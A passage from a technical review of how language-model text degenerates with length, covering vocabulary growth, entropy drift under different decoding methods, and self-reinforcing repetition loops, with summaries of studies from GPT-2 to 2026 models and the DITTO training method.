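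Nakaishi and colleagues also looked for periodic patterns. A phrase that repeats every nine words produces peaks in a text's frequency spectrum at one-ninth and its multiples. Below temperature 1, the number of peaks grew in proportion to text length, so longer texts contained loops with more distinct periods. One text generated at temperature 0.6 kept repeating "The number of schools in the United States".

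Nakaishi and colleagues expect a generated text to avoid becoming repetitive or incomprehensible only up to a certain length, which depends on the temperature. That length is unlimited at the critical temperature and finite at any other, and it shrinks as the temperature moves away from the critical value. A model slightly below its critical temperature would write normally for a while and then become repetitive.

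A toy calculation shows how this could make studies disagree. Suppose a model at some temperature has a one in 10,000 chance at each token of falling into a loop it never escapes. About 10% of its 1,000-token texts would contain a loop, but 91% of its 24,000-token texts would. A researcher who studied only the shorter texts would find the model nearly normal. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest something similar for modern chatbots, which rarely repeat themselves even at low temperatures. The length these chatbots can write without looping may exceed what most tasks require.

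However, nobody has yet measured this length or predicted it from the temperature. A phase transition strictly exists only for infinitely long texts, but the correlation plots use sequences of 1,024 words and punctuation marks. Nakaishi and colleagues also found that the trained model gives human text the highest probability at temperature 1, which they take as evidence that human language is near a critical point. But training minimizes log loss at temperature 1, which nearly guarantees this result. The change in correlations at the same temperature is better evidence.

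The larger Llama models are hard to reconcile with any simple version of the idea. Their best temperature is around 2 by vocabulary growth and around 1.4 by word frequencies, but a single transition should give the same temperature by both measures. If their critical temperature is above 1, pure sampling (temperature 1) is on the repetitive side, and their vocabulary should grow more slowly than that of human text once the texts are long enough. Top-p sampling might have a similar effect in other models because it also narrows the distribution, but neither group tested this.

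### Collections of short texts

Lai, Randhawa and Sheridan (2023), in *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora*, found the opposite of a fall-off, with vocabulary growing faster in model-written abstracts than in the originals. They gave GPT-Neo, a family of base models, the first five words of each of 500,000 medical and biological abstracts from PubMed, a public database, and had the models continue each one to about its original length. They then strung the abstracts together and plotted vocabulary growth across the whole collection. The difference from the originals was smaller with larger models.

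| Collection | Running words (millions) | Types | Heaps exponent β | Types that occur once | Types that occur more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 71.6 | 810,829 | 0.638 | 420,951 | 389,878 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 64.1 | 1,834,958 | 0.792 | 1,482,751 | 352,207 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 66.6 | 1,292,574 | 0.732 | 968,553 | 324,021 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 64.6 | 1,213,606 | 0.723 | 904,344 | 309,262 |

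(The published table has the headings for types and running words swapped. The last column here is the difference between the types and those that occur once.)

The excess consists of types that occur only once. Lai and colleagues noticed that many of these types in the smallest model's output were not recognizable words. A model that writes in pieces of words can join them into a word that does not exist, and each such word counts as a new type.

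Even a low rate of invented words, such as misspellings, is enough to eventually account for most of the vocabulary growth in a large collection. The smallest model produced about 1.06 million more one-time types than the human authors did, or roughly one for every 60 running words. That is two or three per abstract, which would make little difference in a single abstract, where many words are new anyway. But vocabulary growth in the human collection slows until only about one word in 138 is new at the end. Invented words keep appearing at the same rate however long the collection gets, because there is no limit to the number of possible misspellings.

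Without the one-time types, the comparison reverses. All three models have fewer types than the human abstracts, and the shortfall grows with model size, from 10% to 17% to 21%. The generated collections are somewhat shorter, which probably explains 5 to 7 percentage points of each figure. Excluding one-time types is a crude correction, since it also removes genuine rare words, of which the human abstracts surely contain many. Still, the result suggests that the models produced too many invented words and used too few established ones. Larger models make fewer spelling errors, which would explain why their total number of types moves toward the human figure even as their shortage of established words grows.

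A collection of this kind also cannot show what happens late in a long text. The average abstract had about 160 words, and each began with five words by a human author on a new topic. If the model started to repeat itself in one abstract, the next prompt ended the repetition. The collection's curve therefore measures the range of words a model uses across half a million topics, not whether it keeps using new words within one text. GPT-Neo's training data also included PubMed abstracts, so the model was unusually likely to sound like the originals.

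*Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) makes a related distinction for human language, between plots in which each book contributes one point and plots that follow successive stretches of a single work. It also replaces the fixed exponent with one that changes with the logarithm of the text length. So an exponent measured on 70 million words of abstracts can't be compared with one measured on a single text of 24,000 tokens, even if the same author wrote both.

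Older networks had already shown the same surplus of invented words. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, trained LSTMs to generate Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. The vocabulary grew slightly faster than in the original, partly because of invented words such as "inherites" and "agge". An untrained network, which produces random characters, had a growth exponent of about 1 because nearly every string was new. Training lowered the exponent, but never quite to Shakespeare's 0.773. A convolutional network and a simpler recurrent network stayed further above that value than the best LSTM. This supports the suspicion, raised by the 2021 results, that misplaced or invented words keep a weak model's vocabulary curve high.

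In *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018), Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues varied the temperature of an LSTM trained on 18 works by Dickens. The Heaps exponent of its output matched that of Dickens at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.1 the network wrote "I had no doubt that I had no doubt" and then got stuck on another phrase. Temperature therefore had much the same effect in this LSTM as in transformers, causing repetition when it was too low and nonsense when it was too high.

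By the time of ChatGPT, spelling errors had become rare, and the surplus disappeared. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, analyzed a public collection of answers by people and by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. They pooled random sets of 100 to 1,000 answers and found a Heaps exponent of 0.522 for ChatGPT and 0.539 for people. Ten times as much text therefore multiplies the vocabulary by 3.33 for ChatGPT and 3.46 for people, a difference of 4%.

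Bentley and colleagues then looked for changes in abstracts posted on arXiv, a server for scientific papers. Words typical of chatbots became much more common from 2023, but the vocabulary and the Heaps exponent of the abstracts rose slightly faster than before. This doesn't count against a fall-off in long texts, because abstracts are short and each month's collection covers the topics of thousands of researchers. The researchers may also have used a chatbot only to revise a draft.

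Texts with similar exponents can also have very different vocabulary sizes, because the constant $K$ may differ. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared two collections of 8 million words, one written by people and the other by various models responding to many prompts. The human collection had 122,758 types and the generated one had 46,260, only 38% as many. Some of the gap may be due to human misspellings, which increase the count just as GPT-Neo's did. But the models also reused phrases more often. They wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 times in the human collection.

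### Long texts from chatbots

Massaro also compared a memoir published in 2022, which presents itself as the autobiography of ChatGPT, with *The Education of Henry Adams*, by the American historian. The ChatGPT memoir has 2,316 types in 31,147 words. A 31,002-word passage from the start of Adams's book has 4,666, about twice as many. New words keep appearing throughout the ChatGPT memoir, but more slowly than in Adams's.

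The memoir has a limited vocabulary but no loops. It repeats stock phrases instead, such as "as an AI", which occurs 110 times. About 24% of its four-word sequences repeat an earlier one, compared with 1% in Adams's book. But a person assembled the memoir from ChatGPT's answers to many prompts. That person could discard any answer that went wrong, and each new prompt gave the model a fresh start. The memoir therefore cannot show whether the text would have deteriorated in a single long run. The comparison is also limited because Adams was an exceptional stylist and two books are a small sample.

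*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) used more and longer texts, comparing 100 stories from each of four OpenAI models with Project Gutenberg books of the same length. The stories averaged about 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 111,000 for GPT-4o mini, 347,000 for GPT-5 mini, and 601,000, the length of a full novel, for GPT-5.

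She counted repeated strings of characters, not types. One of her measures is the length of the longest string that occurs twice in a text. It grows as a text gets longer, and it grew faster in the earlier models' stories than in human books, a sign of long repetitions with little content. In GPT-5's stories it grew on average about as fast as in human books, which is good evidence that very long verbatim repeats are no longer typical of that model's stories.

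A second measure still separates GPT-5 from human authors. Tanaka-Ishii calculated how fast the variety of character strings increases as the strings get longer. It increased faster in GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini than in novels, where the rate was stable across all four lengths. She interprets this as weaker reuse of material from earlier in the text. In a human novel, expressions come back in new combinations, and GPT-5 seems to do less of this. If so, its stories reuse earlier material less than novels do, whereas a looping text reuses it more. This doesn't determine how many distinct words the stories contain, because a text can combine a few words in many ways.

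*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes vocabulary growth curves for models of 2026. In each conversation, three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. Kong, Lai and colleagues ran three conversations with each of five models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The number of distinct words kept rising to the end in every model, but the conversations stayed close to where they had begun by a measure based on numerical representations of meaning. The models kept finding new words for a narrow range of content, and a growth curve does not detect this kind of repetition.

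A rising curve does not show whether people would have used more words, so Kong and colleagues took six Reddit discussion threads and had four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, write 20,000 tokens on each topic. The human threads had more distinct words. But the published curve averages the four models, so it does not show the result for GPT-5.6 Luna alone. A Reddit thread also has many authors, each with their own vocabulary. Among models too, conversations between more copies of a model contained more distinct words, and a single model talking to itself had a low count.

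These conversations are not continuous texts like those in the 2021 experiment. By default, each contribution had at most 200 tokens, and a model's input contained recent messages and selected older ones instead of the whole conversation. That limited how much earlier text the model could copy.

When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the number of distinct words grew about 36-fold in Phi-4 and 21-fold in GPT-4-mini, whereas Mikhaylovskiy's $R$ falls at high temperatures. Both results can hold because the number of types and $R$ measure different things. A text full of random strings can have an enormous vocabulary and still add fewer new types in its second half than in its first. Counting whole words also makes every random string a new type, while a tokenizer splits it into pieces that have often occurred before. Despite the extra words, the conversations covered a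 narrower range of meaning at temperature 2.

Measurements on ordinary chatbot answers are easier to find, but the texts are short. *Do Large Language Models Produce Texts With "Human-Like" Lexical Diversity?* (2026) compares argumentative essays by 240 people with essays by four ChatGPT models. All four models differed from the human writers on each of six measures, and the newer models differed more. ChatGPT-4.5 had a more varied vocabulary than the older models, although it wrote less. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares models from 2024 and 2026 and warns that rankings by vocabulary size largely reflect how long the answers are. The 2026 models write longer answers, and length alone raises the total number of distinct words and lowers the number per hundred words.

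Among these studies, the newest models with a published growth curve are GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Their curves come from conversations and have no matching human curve. GPT-5 was compared with novels of equal length, but on strings of characters instead of words. The newest models measured on single, uninterrupted texts at a range of temperatures are Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Granite 3.1 and Mixtral, and their human benchmark probably comes from much longer books.

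## How a model's uncertainty drifts as its text lengthens

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. During training, those earlier tokens always come from text that a person wrote, but as the model generates a longer text, more and more of them come from the model itself, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and many suspect that it makes long generated texts deteriorate.

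### Errors that lead to further errors

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, had GPT-2 continue a Wikipedia passage about an officer whose ship could not get past the Union blockade of Savannah. With beam search, the model moved the blockade to 1788 and had the officer try to join the Confederacy that year. Hardly any training text resembles a story about Confederates in 1788, so the model becomes more likely to make another mistake.

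The same problem arises whenever a program learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose its average error per step is $\epsilon$ while it stays on the expert's path. Over $T$ steps, its total error lies between $T\epsilon$, if errors do not build up, and $T^2\epsilon$, if they build up as badly as possible. For a text of 512 tokens, the upper limit is 512 times the lower one.

To find out where GPT-2 falls in this range, Arora and colleagues generated continuations of up to 512 tokens for 20,000 Wikipedia openings. They used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia in place of the human author, and measured error as the gap between the two models' predictions. Sampling at temperature 1 gave 39% more error than would occur without build-up, and greedy decoding gave 61% more. The excess grew with length. Errors therefore do accumulate, but far less than in the worst case, which would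 be an excess of 51,100%. Arora and colleagues cite an opposing study by Tianxing He and colleagues, who found that language models can recover from their own errors, but an excess of 39% is consistent with a good deal of recovery.

Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 gave the smallest excess, 25%, even though a high temperature makes text more disorderly. Beam search and greedy decoding gave the largest excesses and the most repetitive texts. In the greedy texts, 90% of four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3% in human text. This measure of error therefore seems to respond mainly to repetition. That doesn't prove that accumulated errors cause repetition, because a text that loops for another reason would also be unlike anything in Wikipedia.

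### How far entropy can drift

The entropy of a model's predictions gives a more direct view of the change. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* gives a limit on how far a model's entropy per step can diverge from its log loss on human text, which it should match. Cao and colleagues restate it in a simplified form, in which the entropy $H_t$ at step $t$ can differ from the log loss $L_t$ by as much as

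$$|H_t - L_t| \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error per token, measured as how far its log loss exceeds that of a perfect model. The limit on drift grows about tenfold when the text becomes a hundred times longer. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.11 at the first token, 1.01 at the hundredth and 3.17 at the thousandth.

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. Over $t$ tokens, the errors add up to a divergence of $\varepsilon t$ between the model's texts and human texts. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the average of any bounded quantity can differ between the two, and the limit is proportional to the square root of the divergence.

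The simplified formula leaves out a factor of about the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With that factor restored and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, after about 50 tokens the limit exceeds the highest entropy any distribution over the vocabulary can have, and from then on it rules nothing out. So the result shows that good next-token prediction does not guarantee stable text, but it does not predict how large the drift will be or whether entropy will rise above the log loss or fall below it.

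In the experiments, uncertainty rose as the text lengthened, both in transformers and in models that used LSTMs. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on text it generated, an increase from 4.6 to 5.9 bits per token. An LSTM's perplexity rose from 58.3 to 93.1. Two other networks were trained on the same corpus. Perplexity rose from 29.8 to 49.4 in the one that used an LSTM, but only from 28.1 to 34.7 in the other, a transformer.

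### Why larger models drift almost as much

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 base models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with about half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each. Each continuation started from 128 tokens of human text and ran for up to 1,024 generated tokens, sampled without truncation or a change of temperature. Entropy per step rose along the generated texts, whereas log loss did not rise along the human texts. Entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones for Wikipedia articles and stories, but more slowly in larger models for code.

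To explain this, Cao and colleagues propose a toy model of training and generation. The model sees $m$ tokens drawn from a Zipf distribution with exponent $\alpha$ and then generates tokens at the frequencies it counted. If it generates a token that occurred only once in training, it derails and from then on draws from a distribution with higher entropy. They reason that a real model has learned too little about such a token to continue sensibly after it.

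If a text had a one in 1,000 chance of derailing at each token, and derailing added 3 bits of entropy per token, the average entropy across many texts would be 0.3 bits too high at token 100, 1.2 at token 500 and 1.9 at token 1,000. The average would rise smoothly even though each text that derails changes abruptly.

More training data makes derailing less likely, but only slowly, because new data also brings new rare tokens. The number of types seen exactly once grows as $m^{1/\alpha}$, the same power as in Heaps' law. Dividing by $m$ gives the chance of generating one of them:

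$$\text{chance of derailing} \approx C_\alpha\, m^{1/\alpha - 1},$$

where $C_\alpha$ depends only on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the exponent is −0.33, and ten times the data cuts the chance by more than half. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the exponent is −0.09, and ten times the data cuts it by only 19%.

Cao and colleagues measured $\alpha$ in their three collections and compared the predicted exponents with how fast excess entropy shrinks as models get larger. The comparison assumes that developers increase data and model size in proportion.

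| Texts | Zipf exponent α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Across all four families, the exponent is about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. A model with 100 times as many parameters would then have 21% less excess entropy in prose and 75% less in code.

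The agreement is encouraging but rests on three collections, two of which behave alike. Code also has much stricter syntax than prose, so differences other than word frequencies could explain the contrast. The formula assumes an infinite vocabulary, which requires an $\alpha$ above 1. The positive exponent for Wikipedia, which would mean that larger models drift more, falls outside the formula's range. Cao and colleagues say the relationship needs testing on more collections.

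### Trading diversity for stability

Users rarely see this disorder because developers suppress it. Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8 and found that entropy fell. The temperature at which entropy matched the log loss was similar for small and large models, which may be why large models still need about as much truncation as small ones.

Lowering the temperature makes the text more stable but raises the model's log loss on human text. A model has a low log loss only if it gives reasonable probability to everything people write, including unusual choices, so Cao and colleagues use log loss as a measure of diversity. At lower temperatures, the model makes fewer of those unusual choices, many of which would have been new words.

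Instruction tuning has a similar effect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it lowered entropy more in larger models, and the largest ended up with too little entropy, below their log loss. In Llama 3, however, tuning seemed to increase the excess entropy. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer configuration, so it is unclear how general the effect of size is.

They also proved that the trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their method lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to high-entropy continuations, but it is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token and every position. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, offer a practical version. It multiplies each token's probability by $e^{-\alpha H}$, where $H$ is the expected entropy of the few tokens after it and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted in advance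 (unrelated to the Zipf exponent). In their tests, it produced more diverse texts than top-p.

The rule is meant to discourage both gibberish and loops, but a single constant can't penalize both. If $\alpha$ is positive, the rule favors tokens that make the following ones more predictable, and text in a loop is highly predictable. The rule can therefore correct the average entropy of many texts while pushing some of them toward repetition.

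### Drift in the other direction

The results for base models make repetition harder to explain. If errors accumulate and make the model less certain, long texts should become disorderly and full of odd words. But when a text loops, the model becomes almost certain of each next token.

In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) showed that the same model's uncertainty can rise or fall as its text lengthens, depending on the sampling settings. They used the smallest GPT-2 with top-p sampling and with top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. They measured each token's surprise, $-\log_2$ of the probability that the unmodified model gave it, and averaged it over ten 900-token texts per setting. With small values of $k$ or $p$, surprise fell as the texts got longer and repetition increased. With large values, surprise rose and the texts became incoherent.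 At intermediate values, surprise settled at a steady level, as it did in the human continuation.

The samples all continue a passage about the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. With $p = 0.4$, GPT-2 soon began repeating a sentence about Turing's work on a German cipher, and the average surprise was 1.5 bits. With $p = 1$, which is pure sampling, it wrote about extraterrestrial intelligence and extradition to Bavaria, and the average was 6.3 bits. The human text averaged 5.3 bits.

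Uncertainty probably drifts in two directions because each sampling rule shapes the text the model has to continue. Pure sampling sometimes adds a token that fits badly, which makes the next predictions less certain. Strict truncation removes surprising tokens that a person would have used, so the text becomes more predictable than human writing and the next predictions become more certain still. Basu and colleagues left explaining both drifts theoretically to later work.

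They also related surprise to vocabulary. Their measure of repetition is one minus the number of distinct tokens divided by the total, so a 200-token text with 120 distinct tokens has 40% repetition. Across texts of that length, repetition fell almost in a straight line as average surprise rose, and the line was the same for top-k, top-p and different temperatures. GPT-2 XL, which is 13 times as large, repeated slightly less at the same surprise. (The line isn't a law of nature, though. A penalty on words that have already occurred reduced repetition without changing the surprise.)

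Repeats of longer sequences nearly vanished once surprise exceeded about 2.5 to 3 bits, while single-token repetition kept falling well beyond that. GPT-2 texts with a surprise between about 3 bits and the human level of 5.3 bits should therefore contain few repeated sentences but still have fewer distinct words than human text.

Readers may even prefer texts in that range. Basu and colleagues asked 43 people to rate 300-token texts with an average surprise of 2.5, 3, 4 or 5 bits, and those at 3 bits scored best for fluency, coherence and quality. More than half of the raters thought a human had written these texts. If developers choose settings by such ratings, they will reduce the variety of words.

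Their method, Mirostat, adjusts $k$ after every token to hold the average surprise at a chosen target, which stops both kinds of drift. But the text can still repeat itself if the target is too low. With a target of 1.8 bits, one sample contained two statements that "the project was to be conducted by" a group of naval codebreakers.

### Repetition as a response to missing knowledge

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) suggest a possible link between uncertainty and repetition. They propose that models fall back on simpler behavior when they lack the knowledge to continue. The simplest fallback is to repeat earlier text, and the most complex is to invent a plausible falsehood.

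In the main experiment, the researchers wrote 95 questions with up to 15 correct answers each and prompted models to list 25 answers. For example, they asked for 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five. They labeled each answer as correct, invented or repeated. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. The order was the same with other models, question sets and decoding methods.

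Larger models, models with more training and instruction-tuned models repeated less and invented more. When Ivgi and colleagues asked for lists about subjects that don't exist, such as the works of a fictitious manga artist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Raising the temperature also led to fewer repeats and more inventions.

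The order within a list depends partly on how the items are labelled. An item counts as a repeat only if it has already appeared, so repeats are bound to come late. Ivgi and colleagues compared the order with randomly shuffled labels, which ignore this constraint. But the constraint can't explain why correct items come before invented ones.

They also had models write biographies and divided the number of distinct tokens by the total number of tokens. For Wikipedia texts of up to 512 tokens, the ratio was typically 0.7 to 0.8. For the weaker models it dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, which means fewer than 75 distinct tokens where a human text would have 105 to 120. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters showed a similar trend. Vocabulary growth therefore fell off early within a single text, but most of the experiments used greedy decoding or a temperature of 0.5, both of which encourage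 repetition.

Ivgi and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean missing knowledge, which they created through their choice of questions. They note that next-token probabilities may not reflect this uncertainty, because a model that has begun to fall back on repetition can give the repeated tokens high probability. They did not measure entropy, so their results don't show that it rises before a loop begins.

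High uncertainty can lead to disorder under one sampling rule and to repetition under another. Suppose a model listing names has run out of answers and gives 2% probability to each of 45 new names and 5% to each of two names already on the list. The entropy is 5.5 bits, which is high. Pure sampling repeats a name only 10% of the time and otherwise adds a new, probably false one. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.4$ keeps both old names but only 15 of the new ones, so it repeats a name 25% of the time. Greedy decoding always repeats one. Once repetition begins, the model's certainty may rise, and truncation can then remove the remaining alternatives.

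This would explain how base models can show rising entropy and still loop under greedy decoding. Researchers could test this by recording the entropy at the tokens just before the first repeated item in each list.

### A measure that falls for both loops and incoherence

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, look for something that disorder and repetition have in common. At every position in a text, a model gives a log probability to each token in its vocabulary. These tens of thousands of numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per token, and the whole text forms a path through this space. Two points are close together if the model makes nearly the same predictions at both positions.

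The correlation dimension $d$ describes how often the path comes back near its earlier points. If $S(r)$ is the share of pairs of points less than a distance $r$ apart, then for small distances

$$S(r) \propto r^{d}.$$

Points spread along a line have a dimension of 1, and points spread over a surface have a dimension of 2. Articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* averaged 6.27, so halving the distance within which two points count as close leaves about one in 77 of the close pairs. Plainly repetitive texts averaged 1.83, so the same halving leaves more than one in four.

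Du and Tanaka-Ishii then had GPT-4o write normal answers to 20 general questions, along with deliberately repetitive, incoherent and bland answers. They used the model Falcon3-10B to measure them.

| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

Perplexity is lower than normal for repetitive answers and higher for incoherent ones, but the dimension is lower for all three kinds of bad text. Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe deterioration as a sudden collapse of the path into a simpler region, which it usually does not leave. In a separate test, models had to continue a list of random names, and the dimension of the weaker models' output dropped sharply.

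The incoherent answers are a poor match for the disordered text of a drifting base model, though. Their perplexity corresponds to 3.7 bits per token, only slightly more than for the normal answers, while the disordered excerpts that Cao and colleagues printed had an entropy of 7 to 11 bits. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also found that texts with randomly shuffled words have a dimension above ten, far higher than normal. Severe disorder may raise the dimension, and if so, the dimension would separate loops from gibberish just as perplexity does.

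The dimension is also a poor measure of vocabulary, since a text could lose much of its word variety without the dimension falling. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii rewrote ten Japanese novels in a purely phonetic script, the vocabulary shrank about tenfold, but the dimension changed by only 6% on average.

### The prediction for vocabulary growth

If entropy drift were the whole explanation, vocabulary growth would depend on the sampling rule. Under pure sampling, a base model would choose increasingly unlikely tokens, and its growth curve would rise above the human one. Under strict truncation, or in a large instruction-tuned model with too little entropy, the curve would fall below it. The two curves would match at some setting in between. The fall-off that Meister and Cotterell found with top-p sampling fits this explanation if their value of $p$ was low enough to reverse the drift.

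Averaging across texts could make the prediction fail. The lowest-entropy texts that Cao and colleagues printed, from Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, include a long list of tropical storms and apparent copies of Wikipedia articles. These texts come from pure sampling, where average entropy rises. Suppose human text has an entropy of 3 bits, while a tenth of a model's texts loop with almost no entropy and the rest have 3.6 bits. The model's average is about 3.24 bits. Suppose also that in a stretch where human texts add 100 new words, the looping texts add none and the model's other texts add 105. The model's average is then 94.5 new words, so its texts have higher average entropy than human text but slower average vocabulary growth.

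Arora and colleagues found fewer distinct tokens in GPT-2's texts at a temperature of 1.2 (25,225) than in human text (28,739), which seems to contradict the prediction that a high temperature should produce a surplus. But they pooled 20,000 continuations, so their count, like that for the GPT-Neo abstracts, does not show vocabulary growth within a text. They also found more distinct tokens with top-k sampling at $k = 100$ than with plain sampling at temperature 1, which is hard to explain unless the plain sampling was also truncated in some way.

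None of these studies plots entropy per step and vocabulary growth for the same texts. Basu and colleagues came closest, but they related totals for 200-token texts from GPT-2 and did not follow both quantities along a text. A simple test would be to count the types in the texts that Cao and colleagues generated, especially at the temperature where entropy matches log loss. If the vocabulary curve still fell below the human one at that temperature, the cause would have to be something other than a drift in average uncertainty.

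## How repetition makes further repetition more likely

Each time a model repeats a span of text, another repetition becomes more likely, and this feedback is a direct cause of continued looping. Rising uncertainty cannot be what keeps the loop going, because the model becomes almost certain of each next token.

Suppose a text contains the sentence "The museum opened its doors in 1964", and a little later the model writes "The museum" again. Because "opened" followed "The museum" earlier, the model now gives "opened" a higher probability than it did the first time. If the decoding method picks "opened", then "its" gains probability in the same way, and so on to the end of the sentence. Once the text has two copies, every token of a third copy is more probable still. After several copies, most of these probabilities level off close to one.

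A modest rise in each token's probability makes the whole sentence much more likely to be repeated. If every token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.6, pure sampling completes another copy only 0.6% of the time. At 0.8 it does so 11% of the time, at 0.95 60% and at 0.99 90%. Greedy decoding repeats the whole sentence as soon as each token is more probable than any alternative, even if the probabilities are only 0.3. The same feedback can therefore trap greedy decoding in a loop after one or two copies but rarely cause loops under pure sampling.

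### Loops and nonsense in GPT-2

In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues described a "positive feedback loop" in GPT-2 Large, in which a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whether long or short, and even for phrases assembled at random.

The table compares the decoding methods by the share of texts that ended in a loop and by the texts' perplexity under GPT-2 itself.

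| Decoding method | Texts ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.4 |

Greedy decoding, beam search and top-k sampling at a low temperature produced repetitive text, pure sampling produced incoherent text, and top-p sampling largely avoided both problems. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 made the top-k texts loop 11 times as often.

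These figures cover only loops at the very end of a text, so they leave out loops that end earlier and looser reuse of words. They also make wide beams look better than they are, because beam search loops less when it keeps more partial texts, but mostly because the texts get shorter. With 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 tended to stop right after the prompt.

### What each copy adds

Holtzman and colleagues reported the feedback as a side observation, and Jin Xu and colleagues made it the subject of *Learning to Break the Loop*. Xu's team trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then gave it up to 100 copies of the same sentence in a row. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. Supplying the copies themselves let them test any sentence, not just those the model gets stuck on.

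In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. Both directly follow "I love", but the second also has a complete copy of the sentence before it. For all three kinds of sentence, more than 90% of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. With further copies, the average probability and the share of tokens that greedy decoding would pick both kept rising and then leveled off. Chen and Wang found a similar curve in eleven newer instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with a steep climb over the first few copies and then a slow rise.

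The rise contradicts an earlier theory of loops, which treated a language model as predicting each word from the previous word alone. Such a model can loop, but it would give "oranges" the same probability after every "love", no matter how many copies came before. The probability can rise with repetition only if the model also uses text further back than the previous word.

Xu and colleagues also found that more likely sentences reinforce themselves more strongly. Natural sentences rose in probability faster than random ones, and among the Wikipedia sentences, those with a higher initial probability reached higher values. A head start may explain part of this. If each copy multiplied a token's odds by five, a token that started at a probability of 0.2 would reach 0.97 after three copies, while one that started at 0.001 would reach only 0.11. But a head start can't explain a difference in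 the final level, because the second token would catch up after a few more copies.

Whatever its cause, this pattern makes greedy decoding vulnerable to repetition, because greedy decoding writes the probable sentences that are most prone to repeat. Sampling writes less probable sentences, and a random draw can also interrupt a copy partway through. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why Tianxing He and colleagues saw models recover from repetitive text under pure sampling. Once one word differs from the earlier sentence, the model becomes less likely to copy the rest.

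Greedy decoding still causes loops in commercial use. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, report that a system for explaining financial software code stalled in 75% to 80% of runs. In some cases the model listed the same method name over and over until it reached the length limit.

The weaker effect for random words may be peculiar to the model that Xu and colleagues trained. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on two families of Meta models, OPT and LLaMA, with up to 65 billion parameters. When repeated, even random strings of tokens reached a probability close to one. They suggest that the results differ because the models they tested were larger and trained on far more text. In the smallest LLaMA, repeating the ordinary sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from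 0.03 to almost 1.

### Training against the feedback

Xu and colleagues then tried to train the feedback away. Their method, DITTO, gives the model many copies of a sentence and penalizes it unless each token becomes less probable from one copy to the next. If $p_n$ is a token's probability in copy $n$, the loss is

$$-\log\left(1 - \left|\,p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}\right|\right),$$

which is smallest when $p_n = \lambda p_{n-1}$. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for continuing Wikipedia articles. A token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should then have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. Half of the training updates used repeated sentences, and the other half used normal text with the usual objective, so that the model could still repeat names and set phrases where it should.

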